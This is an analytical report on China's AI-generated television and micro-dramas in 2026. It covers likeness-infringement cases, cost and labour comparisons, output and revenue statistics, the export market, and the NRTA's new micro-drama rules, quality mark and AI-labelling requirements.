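One case has produced a ruling, according to Zhao Zhanling, a researcher at China University of Political Science and Law. In a 2026 case before the Beijing Internet Court, a video's makers said the resemblance was a coincidence produced by the model. The court asked them to prove this by showing which prompts had created the character. They could not, so the court inferred that they had infringed deliberately and held them liable. Zhao did not name the parties or say what the makers had to pay. The company that supplied the AI tool was not a party, so the ruling does not settle when such a company would share liability.

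This is a strict test, because the same prompt can give a different face each time, so even an honest producer might fail to recreate a character exactly. It could still show that its prompts and references contained nobody's photograph and tended to produce similar faces, but only if it had kept them. The ruling gives every AI studio a good reason to keep the sort of records that Li's team says it has.

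The best-known case has not been decided yet. The actress Zhao Liying sued over AI dramas on Hongguo (红果), a large micro-drama app, alleging that they used her features without permission and put her likeness on their covers. 21世纪经济报道 names the defendants as Hongguo's operator, the Douyin company that owns it, and an individual surnamed Shi. A district court in Beijing heard the case online on 10 November 2026. Because she also sued the platform, the ruling may help settle how much a company must do about what other people upload.

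A week after the hearing, Hongguo announced that by the end of October it had blocked, removed or corrected 43,992 works suspected of misusing a likeness, and that it had stopped 99% of them itself. 李晓鹏's *AI短剧“盗脸”病，及早治* (2026), a commentary in the Zhejiang Daily, points out that not all suspected works are unlawful. It also notes that the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion in September covering unauthorised digital versions of identifiable people and imitations of their voices, so a producer can't escape liability by saying that AI made the character.

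Complaining can be risky for less famous actors. In August, 华龙网's *北漂女演员身陷AI融脸"罗生门"* (2026) reported that an actress in Beijing had accused the makers of an AI drama of copying her portraits, and that they had denied this and sued her.

### A hundred people for two thousand

Requiring permission to use an actor's face protects actors whose faces producers want, but it doesn't help people an AI production has no need to hire, such as extras, drivers, make-up artists and carpenters. Li told Tencent Tech that his 100 people had done work that would traditionally have taken 2,000. He did not say how long the 2,000 would have worked, and a carpenter hired for two weeks counts the same as an operator hired for three months.

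Budgets provide a rough check. Li's team put in about 300 person-months for 15 episodes, at around 35,000 yuan per person-month. The table uses the prices for conventional production given by Mango's chairman and Li, and the assumption that a conventional production spent its whole budget on people at the same rate.

| Conventional version of 15 episodes | Cost per episode | Labour the budget could buy | Compared with Li's team |
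|---|---|---|---|
| S-grade live-action drama | 4.5 million yuan | About 1,900 person-months | 6 times |
| Top-tier costume drama | 7.2–9 million yuan | About 3,100–3,900 person-months | 10–13 times |
| Animated series, at Li's price | 12 million yuan | About 5,100 person-months | 17 times |

Real productions also pay for sets, equipment and stars, which would lower these ratios, while extras on small daily fees would raise them. Even so, 20 to 1 looks plausible only against the expensive animation Li uses for his other comparisons. AI probably still saved most of the labour that an ordinary live-action drama would need, but a good deal less than he suggests.

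The ratio doesn't mean that 1,900 people lost work either. Mango might never have paid for a conventional fantasy on this scale, so those jobs might never have existed. But Hunan TV would have shown something else at eight o'clock, probably with a cast and crew. The net loss is the work on that other drama, minus the 100 jobs on this one.

The replacement may be more direct in micro-dramas. Li Tao, who runs a production company, told China National Radio that AI dramas now make up 90% of the company's output. For some, the company films real actors for part of the story and generates the rest from their licensed likenesses. For others, it describes a character's age, face and manner to a model, chooses one of the resulting portraits and generates the whole performance from it, without any actor. One company's output doesn't show how many people it used to hire, and the company may simply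 be making more dramas than before. A better measure would be how many days of work crews offer extras in studio towns such as Hengdian in Zhejiang, and how much they pay per day.

The most visible new job is generation operator, but Li Dongshen told Tencent Tech that every new model erases some of the advantage of experience. He compared it to Windows, which people once studied from manuals and now just use. In his view, conventional productions became too expensive partly because experienced directors and crews kept charging more. If he is right about the models, operators will find it hard to raise their rates in the same way, and the job may be a poor replacement for a long career as a camera operator or make-up artist.

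Li admitted that people in the most specialised manual jobs, such as those who only drive nails on a set, would suffer for a while. He expects AI to eventually give more people the chance to make their own work. A set carpenter would need new skills to benefit from that, and Li did not explain who would pay for the training.

Ding Kuan's studio, Jiuziyuan, is an example of the opportunity Li has in mind. It began in 2025 with four people and says it now makes eight to ten productions a year. Ding told 北京青年报 that the very low costs quoted for AI dramas cover only computing, not artists, other staff, rights or marketing. Good AI drama therefore still needs paid workers, but the studio's example concerns people who can write, design or direct, who were never the most at risk.

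### Will nearly everything use AI?

Li told Tencent Tech that within three years 99% of screen content would use AI "more or less", and that the remaining 1% would avoid it as a deliberate aesthetic choice. A filmed drama with one generated background would count towards the 99%, so the forecast could come true while most actors kept their jobs. Performers have more reason to worry about his other prediction, that live-action drama will become a rarity like stage plays, but the 99% figure does not support it.

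Guo Jingyu's views show how different the two predictions are. In April he asked why anyone should use AI to make a fake person when a real one could act the part, and the remark spread widely online. Critics brought it up again when the AI *Soul Ferry* project became public soon afterwards. He told Li that AI drama cannot replace live action. In his costume series *Strange Tales of Tang Dynasty* (唐朝诡事录), he might use AI to generate a shot he could not film, but never the acting. That series would belong to Li's 99%. Guo also compares drama to the theatre, but he draws the opposite conclusion because cinema flourished without wiping out the stage.

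The *Soul Ferry* films fit Guo's view fairly well. They use AI to create dragons and to make three actors look young again, which would have been hard to do with a camera, but they also rely on audiences' affection for those actors' earlier filmed performances. Experts quoted by Jiang likewise thought AI might suit only some genres, such as science fiction and historical drama. If new actors stopped getting filmed roles, fewer would become stars, and studios would eventually have fewer stars' younger faces to license.

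Bona's AI film *Sanxingdui: Future Memories* is harder for Li to explain, because science fiction should have suited the method. Six days after opening in cinemas on 23 October, it had taken only 1.348 million yuan. The makers' share was an estimated 430,000 yuan, and they had spent more than 10 million. Screenings averaged fewer than two people, according to 叶橙子's (2026) New Weekly review, *看完首部AI院线电影，我收回说《牛来》是年度烂片*. The reviewer found the characters' mouths stiff and the plot tired, and thought the big screen exposed faults that a phone would hide. Others asked online why they should pay for AI pictures when so many were free.

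This one failure shows that low production costs alone will not bring in an audience. It is not enough evidence that audiences reject AI films, especially since a 45-yuan ticket is much harder to sell than a title included in a subscription. iQIYI is continuing with both methods, with nine AI feature films in development and a long drama that combines AI with filmed actors, *天行九歌之举世无双*, planned for 2027.

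## Micro-dramas: 800 million users and a flood of AI-made titles

Viewers could try AI dramas on their phones for free, without buying a ticket as they had to for Bona's film. By the time *Post Journey to the West* reached television, most new micro-dramas were AI-made. On 17 September 2026 Wang Xiaoliang, who runs the NRTA's department for online programmes, told a press conference that China had more than 800 million micro-drama users and that the market had passed 100 billion yuan in 2025. Producers had released 430,000 titles from January to August, 13 times as many as in all of 2025, and over 90% of them were AI-made. Xinhua's *China backs live-action dramas as AI-made micro-dramas dominate releases* (2026) reported that Wang also promised support for live-action drama.

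### What the figures count

Producers released about 1,770 titles a day over the 243 days from January to August. *广电总局：中国微短剧用户规模达8.5亿，月活用户超过6亿* (杨, 2026), a DoNews summary of the NRTA's October report, gives a baseline of 33,000 titles for 2025, or about 90 a day. The September multiple of 13 is therefore correct. The total had reached 490,000 by the end of September, nearly 15 times the 2025 figure, but the October report still used the multiple of 13.

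Most of the increase had come by the end of March. The industry's association counted about 128,000 releases in the first quarter, according to *AI要给微短剧“洗牌”？*, a report by 霍, 窦 and 杨 (2026) for the overseas edition of the People's Daily. That is about 1,420 a day. The next five months must have averaged nearly 2,000 a day, and September had about 60,000 more releases, again about 2,000 a day. The totals are rounded, but output seems to have levelled off by the autumn.

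Only about 6,000 of the first quarter's titles were not AI-made, which is a rate of 24,000 a year, compared with 33,000 titles of all kinds in 2025. Live-action output may therefore have fallen, but most of the AI titles added to total output rather than replacing live-action ones.

A "title" may also be just one season of a series. The charts on Hongguo, ByteDance's free micro-drama app, list each season separately. If the regulator counts the same way, one busy team can add a dozen titles in half a year.

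The figure of 800 million users includes viewers of all micro-dramas, whether or not they are AI-made. The October report put the total at 850 million and monthly viewers at over 600 million, so up to 250 million users may watch only occasionally or have stopped. The audience did not necessarily grow by 50 million between September and October, since "more than 800 million" could already have meant 850 million. A better comparison is with the nearly 700 million users that the regulator reported for 2025, according to Yicai's *China’s Micro-Drama Output Soars Past 2025 Total as AI Production Booms*.

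The 100 billion yuan figure is for 2025, before most of the AI titles existed, so it mainly measures what live-action micro-dramas earned. iiMedia Research's estimate for the same year was lower, at 67.8 billion yuan. For 2026, a Beijing industry association expects more than 120 billion, while a Peking University team led by Zhang Dandan thought 200 billion possible (张, 蒋 and colleagues (2026), in *2025年中国微短剧产业格局与就业发展报告*). These gaps probably come from different definitions of the market, such as whether to count what producers spend on advertising their dramas.

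### How people watch and who pays

Episodes fill an upright phone screen and may last only 90 seconds (China Daily, 2025). Often the app's recommendation software picks a drama for viewers, they swipe it away or keep watching, and the software uses that response to pick the next. Writers therefore put something startling near the beginning and end each episode just before a revelation. Fang Han, the chief executive of Kunlun Tech (昆仑万维), a Chinese company that runs micro-drama apps abroad, claims that people need a quick jolt every 13 seconds on average.

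Hongguo does not charge viewers. It shares its advertising revenue with producers based on how much people watch, as *从“真人”到“漫人”* (师天浩, 2026) explains. In February 2026, users spent an average of 125 minutes a day on the app. By July it had 168 million daily users, more than the 155 million of Tencent Video, iQIYI, Youku and Mango TV combined, according to *AI短剧狂飙40万部，“电子泔水”喂饱全民* (侯虹斌, 2026), a commentary on Huxiu.

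Other apps give away the opening episodes and charge for the rest. Kunlun's DramaWave charges viewers, while its FreeReels relies on advertising. A paid app needs fewer viewers, but they must badly want to know what happens next, while a free app can earn something from people who watch idly.

Producers in China now earn much less from the free model. 侯 reports that 10,000 plays used to earn 30 to 100 yuan and now earn 5 to 10. At that rate, a drama that cost 100,000 yuan would need 100 million to 200 million plays to recover its cost. One producer, Yao Shi, complained to 钛媒体, in *仅仅半年，6亿人“中毒”AI短剧*, that the platforms show makers only the final sum each month, not the total pool or the formula for dividing it.

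### A 60-episode drama, filmed and generated

Hunan Yuzhou Culture Media used to film mid-budget micro-dramas. Its head, whom 霍 and colleagues call Wen Huan, moved the company to AI at the beginning of 2026 because there was less and less of that work. According to Wen, filming a drama of 60 two-minute episodes cost 500,000 to 600,000 yuan and took a crew of several dozen about a month. An AI version costs 2,000 to 3,000 yuan an episode.

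Wen's team now chooses the script and hands it to a contractor, who generates reference pictures and then clips, much as Li's team did. A director, an editor and a producer can run the project. If each clip lasts 15 seconds, the finished drama needs at least 480 of them, and Wen says the joins between clips are not always smooth. Better productions keep trying to fix the rough joins, which raises the cost, while cheap ones leave them in.

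Fang gave a different comparison for a drama of the same number of episodes in an interview with 第一财经, in *AI短剧出海* (2026).

| | Filmed | AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| Wen: cost of the drama | 500,000–600,000 yuan | 120,000–180,000 yuan |
| Wen: cost per minute | 4,200–5,000 yuan | 1,000–1,500 yuan |
| Fang: cost of the drama | About 2 million yuan | About 100,000 yuan |
| Fang: people | 40–50 | 15 |
| Fang: production time | – | About a quarter as long |

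Wen saved between 64% and 80%, and Fang saved 95%. Their AI costs are roughly the same, but Fang's price for filming is more than three times Wen's. Kunlun itself gave a third comparison in November, when it told investors that a filmed drama for overseas viewers cost $150,000 to $200,000 and an AI one of the same size under $20,000, according to 金融界's *昆仑万维：同等体量AI短剧成本可控制在2万美元以内* (2026). By those figures, filming costs about eight to ten times as much as AI, compared with 20 times by Fang's. As with the Hunan series, the size of the saving depends mainly on what kind of filmed drama AI is compared with.

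Fang's staffing figures are more informative. Fifteen people working for a quarter of the time put in about a twelfth of the labour of a crew of 40 to 50. Most of the saving therefore comes from labour, and the rest presumably from sets, equipment and travel.

Some producers spend far less than either of them. 侯 puts the usual price of an AI title at 30,000 to 50,000 yuan. The lowest reported rate for AI animation is 350 yuan a minute, in 新浪网's *海外短剧付费前十中国占9席 AI漫剧单分钟制作成本最低350元* (2026), and two hours at that rate would cost 42,000 yuan. A screenwriter told 第一财经, in *AI改写出海短剧* (2026), that a rushing writer could finish a script in a day or two and a team could turn it into a 30-episode drama in three days. AI sometimes writes the scripts too. *Post Journey to the West*, at 22,500 yuan a minute, cost at least 15 times as much as Wen's AI dramas.

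Prices fell this far because the video models improved. Creators interviewed by 钛媒体 date the change to early 2026, when Seedance 2.0 and Kuaishou's rival model, Kling 3.0, made generated people look much more like filmed ones. Before that, many AI titles were little more than comic-book pictures with a narrator. Staff at the Hengdian studios told 霍 and colleagues in the spring that far fewer crews were coming to film than a year earlier. They gave no numbers, but their account is some evidence that crews were losing work.

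### How many titles succeed

Huang Qiang, a vice president of Kunlun Tech, said at a conference in Beijing in late November that about 2,450 of the 490,000 titles released by September had become hits. The Xinhua report of his remarks, *AI-made micro-dramas boom in China as industry turns to quality* (Zhang, 2026), does not define a hit. Since 2,450 is exactly 0.5% of 490,000, Huang probably calculated the figure from a percentage instead of counting the hits.

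The percentage may come from DataEye, a company that tracks micro-dramas. It found that 1,055 of the 221,900 AI titles that appeared on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, in the first half of 2026 had passed 100 million plays, according to 虎嗅's *我们盘点了半年数据，发现22万部AI短剧，播放量破亿的不到千分之五* (2026). That is just under 0.5%. If Huang used this figure, he counted titles with over 100 million plays as hits and applied a rate for AI titles on one platform to every micro-drama in the country.

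A low hit rate doesn't prove that AI dramas are bad. Thirteen times as many titles are competing for viewers who cannot watch 13 times as much, so the proportion of hits would have fallen even if the average drama had stayed as good. A fairer test of quality would compare the share of viewers who finish an AI drama after the app shows them the first episode with the share who finish a live-action drama on the same subject.

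DataEye took 50 million plays as the break-even point, and fewer than 1.3% of the AI titles reached it. At 侯's rates, 50 million plays earn 25,000 to 50,000 yuan, which would pay for a very cheap title but not for one of Fang's. The test also leaves out whatever a drama earns elsewhere, including abroad. The true proportion of titles that recover their costs could be higher or lower than 1.3%, but the typical title would need a great deal of other income to be profitable.

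In the Xinhua account, Huang also said that even with the best video models, Kunlun's success rate in turning a batch of 100 generated clips into one good drama had never exceeded 20%. He blamed badly organised work more than the models. The claim is hard to interpret, because 100 clips of 15 seconds would last only 25 minutes, far less than a normal 60-episode drama. He may have meant short pilots, or that no more than 20 clips in 100 were good enough to use. Either way, the rate depends on what Kunlun considered good, so it can't be meaningfully multiplied by the 0.5% or compared with it.

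The few successes can be extremely profitable. 钛媒体 reports that a core team of three made 12 seasons of *万妖图录传*, a fantasy series about demons, in half a year, and estimates their profit at 6 million to 20 million yuan. A film-school graduate who works under the name Hai Niu makes one or two AI dramas a month for overseas apps and told 第一财经 that each makes a profit of only 20,000 to 30,000 yuan. A million users had saved one of his dramas. He supposes everyone is waiting for a hit.

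### Releases and viewing

Few people watched AI dramas at the start of 2026, although producers were releasing many of them. 刘岑兮 (2026), in *从嫌弃到“真香”？AI短剧流量“超车”*, an article for the Hunan news site Voc, reports that new AI dramas outnumbered live-action ones 50 to 1 in the first quarter but had only 4% as many plays. The average live-action title therefore had about 1,250 times as many plays as the average AI one. 虎嗅 gives the same ratios for the Spring Festival season alone, so one of the articles may have the period wrong.

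In early April an AI drama based on *Journey to the West* became the first to outscore every live-action title on Hongguo's popularity measure. In the second week of July AI dramas took four of the top five places on the app's main chart and seven of the top ten. By mid-September they held 77 of the top 99, 钛媒体 reports.

Even then, a live-action drama was roughly two and a half to five times as likely as an AI one to reach the chart, if AI titles made up 90% to 95% of releases and 78% of the chart. This is approximate because the chart may include older dramas, but the gap had clearly shrunk since the first quarter.

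Popularity charts don't show how viewers divide their time. The best evidence on that comes from the business site 36Kr. 凤凰网's *5个人里4个在看AI内容，红果员工：通吃男女老少，就是一款国民App* (2026) cites its finding that time spent on AI dramas on Hongguo had overtaken time spent on live action in the first half of the year. Of every five users, two were watching realistic AI characters, two 3D animation and one real actors. AI dramas had a tiny share of plays in the first quarter, so they more likely moved ahead towards the end of the half-year than led over the whole six months. Many people must also watch more than one kind, so the split between users can't be taken literally.

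Viewers may be less attached to these dramas than the charts suggest, but the evidence for this has weakened. In early August, 刘岑兮 noticed that very few AI titles appeared on Hongguo's lists of dramas that people had saved or reserved in advance, and concluded that viewers would let an AI drama play without caring enough to follow it. Six weeks later, 钛媒体 wrote that AI titles had taken over the list of saved dramas too.

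### Selling abroad

Chinese micro-dramas have more than 80% of the market outside China, according to He Biao, the NRTA's deputy head. 虎嗅 puts Chinese companies' share in 2025 at about 95% of revenue and 80% of downloads, so He Biao's figure may refer to downloads. In the first nine months of 2026, Chinese-backed apps took nine of the top ten places by in-app purchases and all ten by downloads.

The NRTA's October report forecasts that the overseas market will exceed $6 billion in 2026, up 67% from 2025. That implies about $3.6 billion for 2025, but 第一财经 puts that year's overseas revenue at only $2.06 billion. The larger totals probably include money earned outside the micro-drama apps, since DataEye also forecasts $6 billion but expects only half of it to come from apps.

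By the end of September, more than 60% of the micro-dramas China exported were AI-made, a lower share than at home. DataEye expects AI titles to earn over $4 billion of the $6 billion it forecasts. That would be a rapid change from May, when they received only about 30% of the money TikTok shared with micro-drama producers.

About 89% of the exports in September were translations of Chinese dramas, and companies made the other 11% for a local market. A company that sells translation services told 第一财经 that AI translation costs 300 to 500 yuan a drama, compared with 1,500 to 3,000 for human translation. A freelance translator whom the article calls Lin Feng once earned over 10,000 yuan a month from this work, but received no orders after June and now teaches languages. Translation doesn't remove cultural differences, though. Fang says that foreign viewers don't understand the quarrels between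 wives and mothers-in-law that Chinese audiences enjoy, and that werewolves sell better than vampires in Europe and America.

Kunlun is the clearest case of a company betting on AI exports. More than 95% of new titles on its DramaWave app in September were AI-made, and its drama apps took in nearly $100 million that month, according to 金融界's *昆仑万维(300418.SZ)：9月AI短剧平台业务单月流水近1亿美元，商业化进展显著* (2026). The company says its good AI dramas do better than live action at keeping viewers to the end and persuading them to pay, but comparing only good AI dramas with live-action ones in general favours AI. Costs in the drama business rose 406% in the first half of the year, while its gross margin fell from 83% to 67%. Kunlun was still losing money, excluding one-off gains.

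Advertising explains much of the trouble. 虎嗅, citing the data company Diandian, reports that exporters spend about half their money on attracting viewers, mostly through Meta and Google, and a fifth on making the dramas. Lin Qiwen of DataEye told 第一财经 that production costs had fallen by about 90% while the price of attracting viewers had more than doubled. Suppose a project once spent 20 yuan on production, 50 on attracting viewers and 30 on everything else. It would now spend 2, 100 and 30, raising the total from 100 yuan to 132. Diandian's proportions may already reflect cheap AI production, in which case there is even less left to save.

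Downloads of overseas micro-drama apps rose 79% in the first half of 2026, but in-app purchases rose only 13%, to $1.27 billion, so purchase revenue per download fell by more than a third. Some new users may be using free apps, which earn advertising income that these figures exclude. Still, 虎嗅 reports that 80% to 90% of export projects fail to recover their costs.

### Compared with a 40-minute episode

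All 60 episodes of Wen's drama together run as long as three episodes of *Post Journey to the West*. Its makers still have to keep the same faces recognisable for two hours, but each episode needs only about eight 15-second clips. A 40-minute episode needs about 160, and its scenes have to let fear or grief build up. The short form hides weaknesses in continuity and emotional build-up well because the audience expects a shock and a sudden stop.

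Viewers also forgive more in micro-dramas than in prime-time dramas, such as the one that drew complaints about Granny Qingluo's walking stick. A doctoral student told 刘岑兮 about an AI drama in which six people walked into a room and four sat down to eat, and the heroine cut up a sweet potato that turned into shredded carrot. The student was still following the series. Another viewer, aged 47, called micro-dramas mental snacks, mostly junk food but tasty enough.

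The greatest difference is in who loses money when a show fails. Hunan TV has to choose one drama for eight o'clock, and Mango TV has to pay for it before knowing whether subscribers and advertisers will follow. Hongguo can accept hundreds of titles a day, use software to test them on viewers, and pay most of their makers very little. At Huang's rate of one hit in 200 and Fang's price of 100,000 yuan, the industry spends about 20 million yuan on production for every hit, not much less than the 27 million projected for all 30 episodes of *Post Journey to the West*. Many small producers put up that 20 million, and most of them lose what they spend.

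## The September 2026 rules for micro-dramas and AI labels

Since 1 September 2026, the day after *Post Journey to the West* premiered, micro-dramas have needed an official permit, an official approval or a platform's programme number to be shown in China. The rule comes from the Measures for the Development and Management of Micro-Dramas (微短剧发展管理办法), which the NRTA adopted on 27 July. 新华社's *9月1日起，《微短剧发展管理办法》正式施行* (2026) reproduces the order.

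王 (2025) reported for Xinhua that an NRTA notice of February 2024, published a year later, had already sorted micro-dramas into three levels and required a permit or registration for all of them. The Measures put this into a formal regulation, which 证券时报 notes has more legal force than the earlier guidance. The public could comment on the NRTA's June draft until 23 July, four days before the final version was adopted. The draft's first two chapters barely changed.

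### Which dramas, and who reviews them

The Measures cover serials with episodes under 20 minutes, a clear theme, a continuous plot and developed characters. They apply to any screen, including television channels, phones, watches, cars and public displays, as long as the audience is the public in China. A drama that Kunlun released only on its overseas apps therefore seems to fall outside them. *Post Journey to the West* also falls outside them because its episodes last 40 minutes.

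| Class | What belongs in it | Before production | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Larger budgets, or any budget if the main plot involves a special subject | The producer registers the project with a plot summary, and the NRTA publishes its title | The provincial bureau or the NRTA reviews the finished drama and issues a distribution permit |
| Two | Medium budgets, ordinary subjects | Provinces may require registration | Usually the provincial bureau reviews the finished drama and issues an approval document |
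| Three | Small budgets, ordinary subjects | No registration required | The platform reviews the drama, gives it a programme number and reports it to the regulator |

The special subjects are politics, the military, diplomacy, national security, the Communist Party's united front work, ethnic affairs, religion, the courts and the police. So a 30,000-yuan AI drama about a detective could need the same permit as an expensive one. Its maker would also need a production licence, which an amateur is unlikely to have. On 4 September the NRTA added that platforms may not carry special-subject micro-dramas that individuals make and upload themselves, according to 证券时报.

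The Measures give no budget figures and leave the NRTA to set and adjust them. 新民周刊 (2025) reported that under the 2024 system, the NRTA reviewed dramas costing over 1 million yuan, provinces reviewed those between 300,000 and 1 million, and platforms reviewed anything cheaper. If the new limits are similar, AI can lower a drama's cost enough to change who reviews it. The 60-episode drama that Wen Huan's company used to film for 500,000 to 600,000 yuan would have gone to provincial officials, while her AI version, at 120,000 to 180,000 yuan, would go to the platform that hopes to earn money from it.

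Yang Ji, an associate professor at the Communication University of Zhejiang, defends the classes in Legal Daily's *《微短剧发展管理办法》施行划出11条内容红线* (2026) as a way to focus official attention on sensitive subjects and dramas with wide reach. But a drama's budget doesn't reliably indicate its reach, since a very cheap AI title can get 100 million plays.

Officials have 20 days to decide on a class-one drama, including ten for expert review, and must give written reasons if they refuse. A producer who changes the main characters' roles or the overall direction of the story has to register the project again. The Measures contain no provision like the trial that let Li Dongshen's long drama air in parts.

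### What platforms must do

Each platform must have an editor-in-chief responsible for its micro-dramas and report that person's name to the regulator. The platform must check the permits of class-one and class-two dramas and review every class-three drama itself. If five apps carry the same class-three title, each must review its own version and issue its own number. A platform that brings back an old class-three title must review it again.

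Short amateur videos that merely resemble micro-dramas are regulated more lightly, through patrols and emergency procedures. But the notice of 4 September requires platforms to review any actual micro-drama that a user uploads.

The rules also require platforms to assess their recommendation algorithms regularly, recommend good dramas first and avoid models that encourage addiction or overspending. The NRTA can control the proportion of micro-dramas on air, their timing and which ones get prominent promotion. It could presumably use this broad power to favour live action.

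The penalties depend on the offence:

- For showing a micro-drama without authorisation, the Measures refer to the penalties in the national broadcasting regulations.
- For banned content, officials can order corrections and suspend updates. Serious cases again fall under the broadcasting regulations, which have long provided for fines of 10,000 to 50,000 yuan and the loss of a licence.
- For departing from the registered project or the approved version, or for taking a drama to a second regulator after the first has received it, the fine is up to 100,000 yuan.

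The largest of these fines is roughly what Fang Han's AI dramas cost to make, so it could ruin a small studio, but it would barely affect an app with 168 million daily users. For a platform, losing its licence or having to stop releasing episodes would be worse.

### The moss flower mark

Micro-dramas received their own official emblem on the same day. The moss flower mark (苔花标) takes its name from a line by the Qing dynasty poet Yuan Mei, in which moss flowers as small as grains of rice still try to bloom like peonies. According to IT之家, cinema films already had a dragon mark and television dramas a flying celestial figure. The new mark is gold on red. Starting with class-one dramas, it fills the opening for three seconds and then stays in the top right corner of each episode.

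The mark has separate versions for live-action, AI and interactive micro-dramas, according to Xinhua. The AI version has a letter A drawn to look like 人, the Chinese character for "person", with a bar across it. Producers may not recolour or crop the mark, or invent a permit number for it. IT之家 reported that all new releases had to carry the mark by the end of October.

The mark shows that a drama has been through the system. For a class-three drama, that may mean only that the platform's own staff approved it. Viewers could easily mistake the mark for a sign of quality, especially since the regulator hopes it will improve the industry's reputation.

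### The AI label

The duty to tell viewers that AI made a programme is older than the Micro-Drama Measures. It comes from a rule on labelling AI-generated content (人工智能生成合成内容标识办法) that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the NRTA and two ministries issued in March 2025. The rule took effect on 1 September that year.

The 2025 rule requires two labels. The first is visible, and on a video it must appear on the opening frame and near the player. The maker may repeat it in the middle or at the end. The second is hidden in the file's metadata, the information stored with the video, and records that AI generated the content. Platforms check for this record and add a visible notice if they find it. If they don't find it, but the uploader says AI made the video or the platform detects signs of it, the notice must say that the video may be, or is suspected to be, AI-generated.

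Metadata is a weak safeguard for drama because an editor joins hundreds of clips to make one serial, and editing software can strip the metadata out. Accurate labelling therefore depends heavily on the uploader being honest.

Article 34 of the Micro-Drama Measures adds that an AI-made micro-drama must carry a notice in a conspicuous place in every episode, which matters on an app where people may start partway through a series. The Measures also cover television, so a ten-minute AI serial on Hunan TV would need the notice too.

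The rules are less clear for long dramas on television. The 2025 rule applies to internet services, so it covers *Post Journey to the West* on Mango TV. Hunan TV's broadcast signal is not an internet service, and Article 34 doesn't apply to 40-minute episodes, so neither rule plainly requires a notice on the broadcast. The NRTA could still ask for one when it reviews a drama, and a producer would probably supply the same labelled version to both outlets. A national radio and television law could settle the matter. Chen (2026) reported in *China’s micro-drama users surpass 800 million as market tops 100 billion yuan* that the NRTA is speeding up work on one.

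Article 34 also doesn't specify how much AI makes a drama "AI-made". A filmed serial with one generated dragon could carry the same notice as a serial with no actors. If Li is right that almost everything will soon use some AI, viewers will learn very little from a label that doesn't distinguish between the two.

### Permission for faces and voices

On 2 September the NRTA held a meeting about AI micro-dramas that blend real people's faces or voices into new characters. According to 证券时报, the participants agreed that makers need those people's clear permission for any such blending. Whether a drama infringes someone's rights would depend on the character's overall features, how the makers used them, what they intended and whether the platform had made the necessary checks.

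The approach agreed at the meeting goes further than the courts' usual test of whether a face is recognisable. A producer who blends 20 strangers' photographs into an unrecognisable face might win in court, but would still need 20 permissions under this approach. The meeting's conclusions are not law, though platforms have good reason to follow them.

Wang Xiaoliang of the NRTA took up the demand at the press conference on 17 September. *China strengthens oversight as AI fuels micro-drama boom* (Cui Can, 2026) reports that platforms will have to verify that creators have permission to use a person's likeness or voice. This is simple enough when a producer has licensed an actor's face, as with the *Soul Ferry* films, because the platform can inspect the contract. When the producer says that the model invented the face, there is no contract, and the platform has to decide whether the face is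 a real person's. It can compare the face with those of famous actors, but it has no comparable list of ordinary people. It could also ask for the prompts and reference pictures, although this would be less effective against dishonest producers than careless ones.

### Do AI dramas break the rules more often?

Wang also said that 68,000 micro-dramas had been taken down since the start of the year for breaking the rules, and that platforms had penalised more than 1,200 accounts. The campaign focused on vulgar or harmful material, content unsuitable for children, and piracy. AI dramas made up over 90% of the content involved.

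AI dramas made up over 90% of releases, so they would account for about that share of removals even if they broke the rules no more often than live-action dramas. Because the live-action share is so small, slightly different percentages could greatly change the comparison.

| AI share of releases | AI share of removals | Removal rate of AI titles compared with others |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 91% | About half |
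| 93% | 93% | The same |
| 91% | 95% | Nearly twice |
| 74% | 91% | About 3.6 times |

The first three rows fit what Wang said. The last row uses a different count, which Legal Daily took from the industry association. It covers 367,000 releases in the first half of the year, of which just over 74% were AI-made. AI dramas do look much worse on that count.

However, the two counts can't be based on the same definitions. For AI titles to make up 90% of the 430,000 releases by the end of August, they would have to be at least 88% of the first 367,000, even if every title released in July and August was AI-made. Perhaps the association defines AI drama more narrowly, or counts a title again for each platform that carries it. Either way, it would be wrong to divide the regulator's removals by the association's releases.

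Even an exact removal rate would partly reflect which dramas the regulator chose to check. Some of the 68,000 titles may also date from earlier years. In a better test, the same reviewers would apply the same rules to random samples of AI and live-action dramas released in the same month on similar budgets.

Even if AI dramas are no worse than others, their number could worry the regulator. If Wang's percentage applies to the removals, they included more than 61,000 AI titles in under nine months, nearly twice the number of all micro-dramas released in 2025.

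### Money for live action, and for AI

"Live-action dramas are the mainstay of quality productions," Wang told the press conference, in Xinhua's translation. He promised these dramas financial support and dedicated sections on the platforms.

It is unclear who will pay. Science and Technology Daily's *微短剧市场规模突破千亿* (2026) quotes Wang as saying "we" are putting up real money, and "we" seems to mean the regulator. But according to Cui, the NRTA has encouraged the platforms to provide it. None of these reports mentions an amount or a recipient, so the promise can't be compared with what platforms already spend. The best-documented platform subsidy is iQIYI's extra 20% for films made entirely with AI.

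On 11 September, 证券时报 reported that a Jiangxi cultural investment company and a fund manager were putting 3.98 million yuan into two micro-dramas about clean government. One of them, *开标之战*, was among the first 11 titles to receive the new permit. An average of about 2 million yuan each is a lot for micro-dramas, but the investors wanted to promote an anti-corruption message, and the announcement doesn't give live action as a reason for the investment.

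City governments support both live-action and AI production. Beijing's broadcasting fund subsidizes scripts and production, and may give extra awards to dramas shot mainly in the city, which helps live-action producers. Shenzhen's 2026 support scheme has one category for filming in the city and another for AI and ultra-high-definition micro-dramas. In May, Shanghai announced a package specifically for AI micro-dramas, including help with computing power, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to support quality development of AI-powered micro dramas* (2026).

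These policies are compatible if officials want AI companies to grow without losing the film crews. Wang's stated reason for backing live action was quality, but jobs are also at stake. 张 and colleagues estimated that micro-dramas directly employed about 690,000 people in 2025, for a total of 36.85 million days of work. That averages only about 53 days per person, so many of these jobs were short. The total also averages about 1,100 days for each of the year's 33,000 releases, or 37 people working for a month.

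Supporting live action may only slow the change. Fu Weiwei, a director who has moved from filming to AI dramas with lifelike characters, told Chen that the transition was irreversible. The regulator is aiming for 1,000 good micro-dramas this year, a tiny fraction of what producers release.

### Small producers, censorship and the number of reviews

The regulator justified stricter rules by pointing to the repetition and distorted values it saw as the industry grew. Zhang Zizhong, a researcher at Zhejiang University, told Legal Daily that competition for traffic had pushed creators towards short-term results, and that small experimental dramas should have more room than big ones. The three classes give them some room, since class three avoids the 20-day official review, which would be crippling for a team that makes an AI drama in three days.

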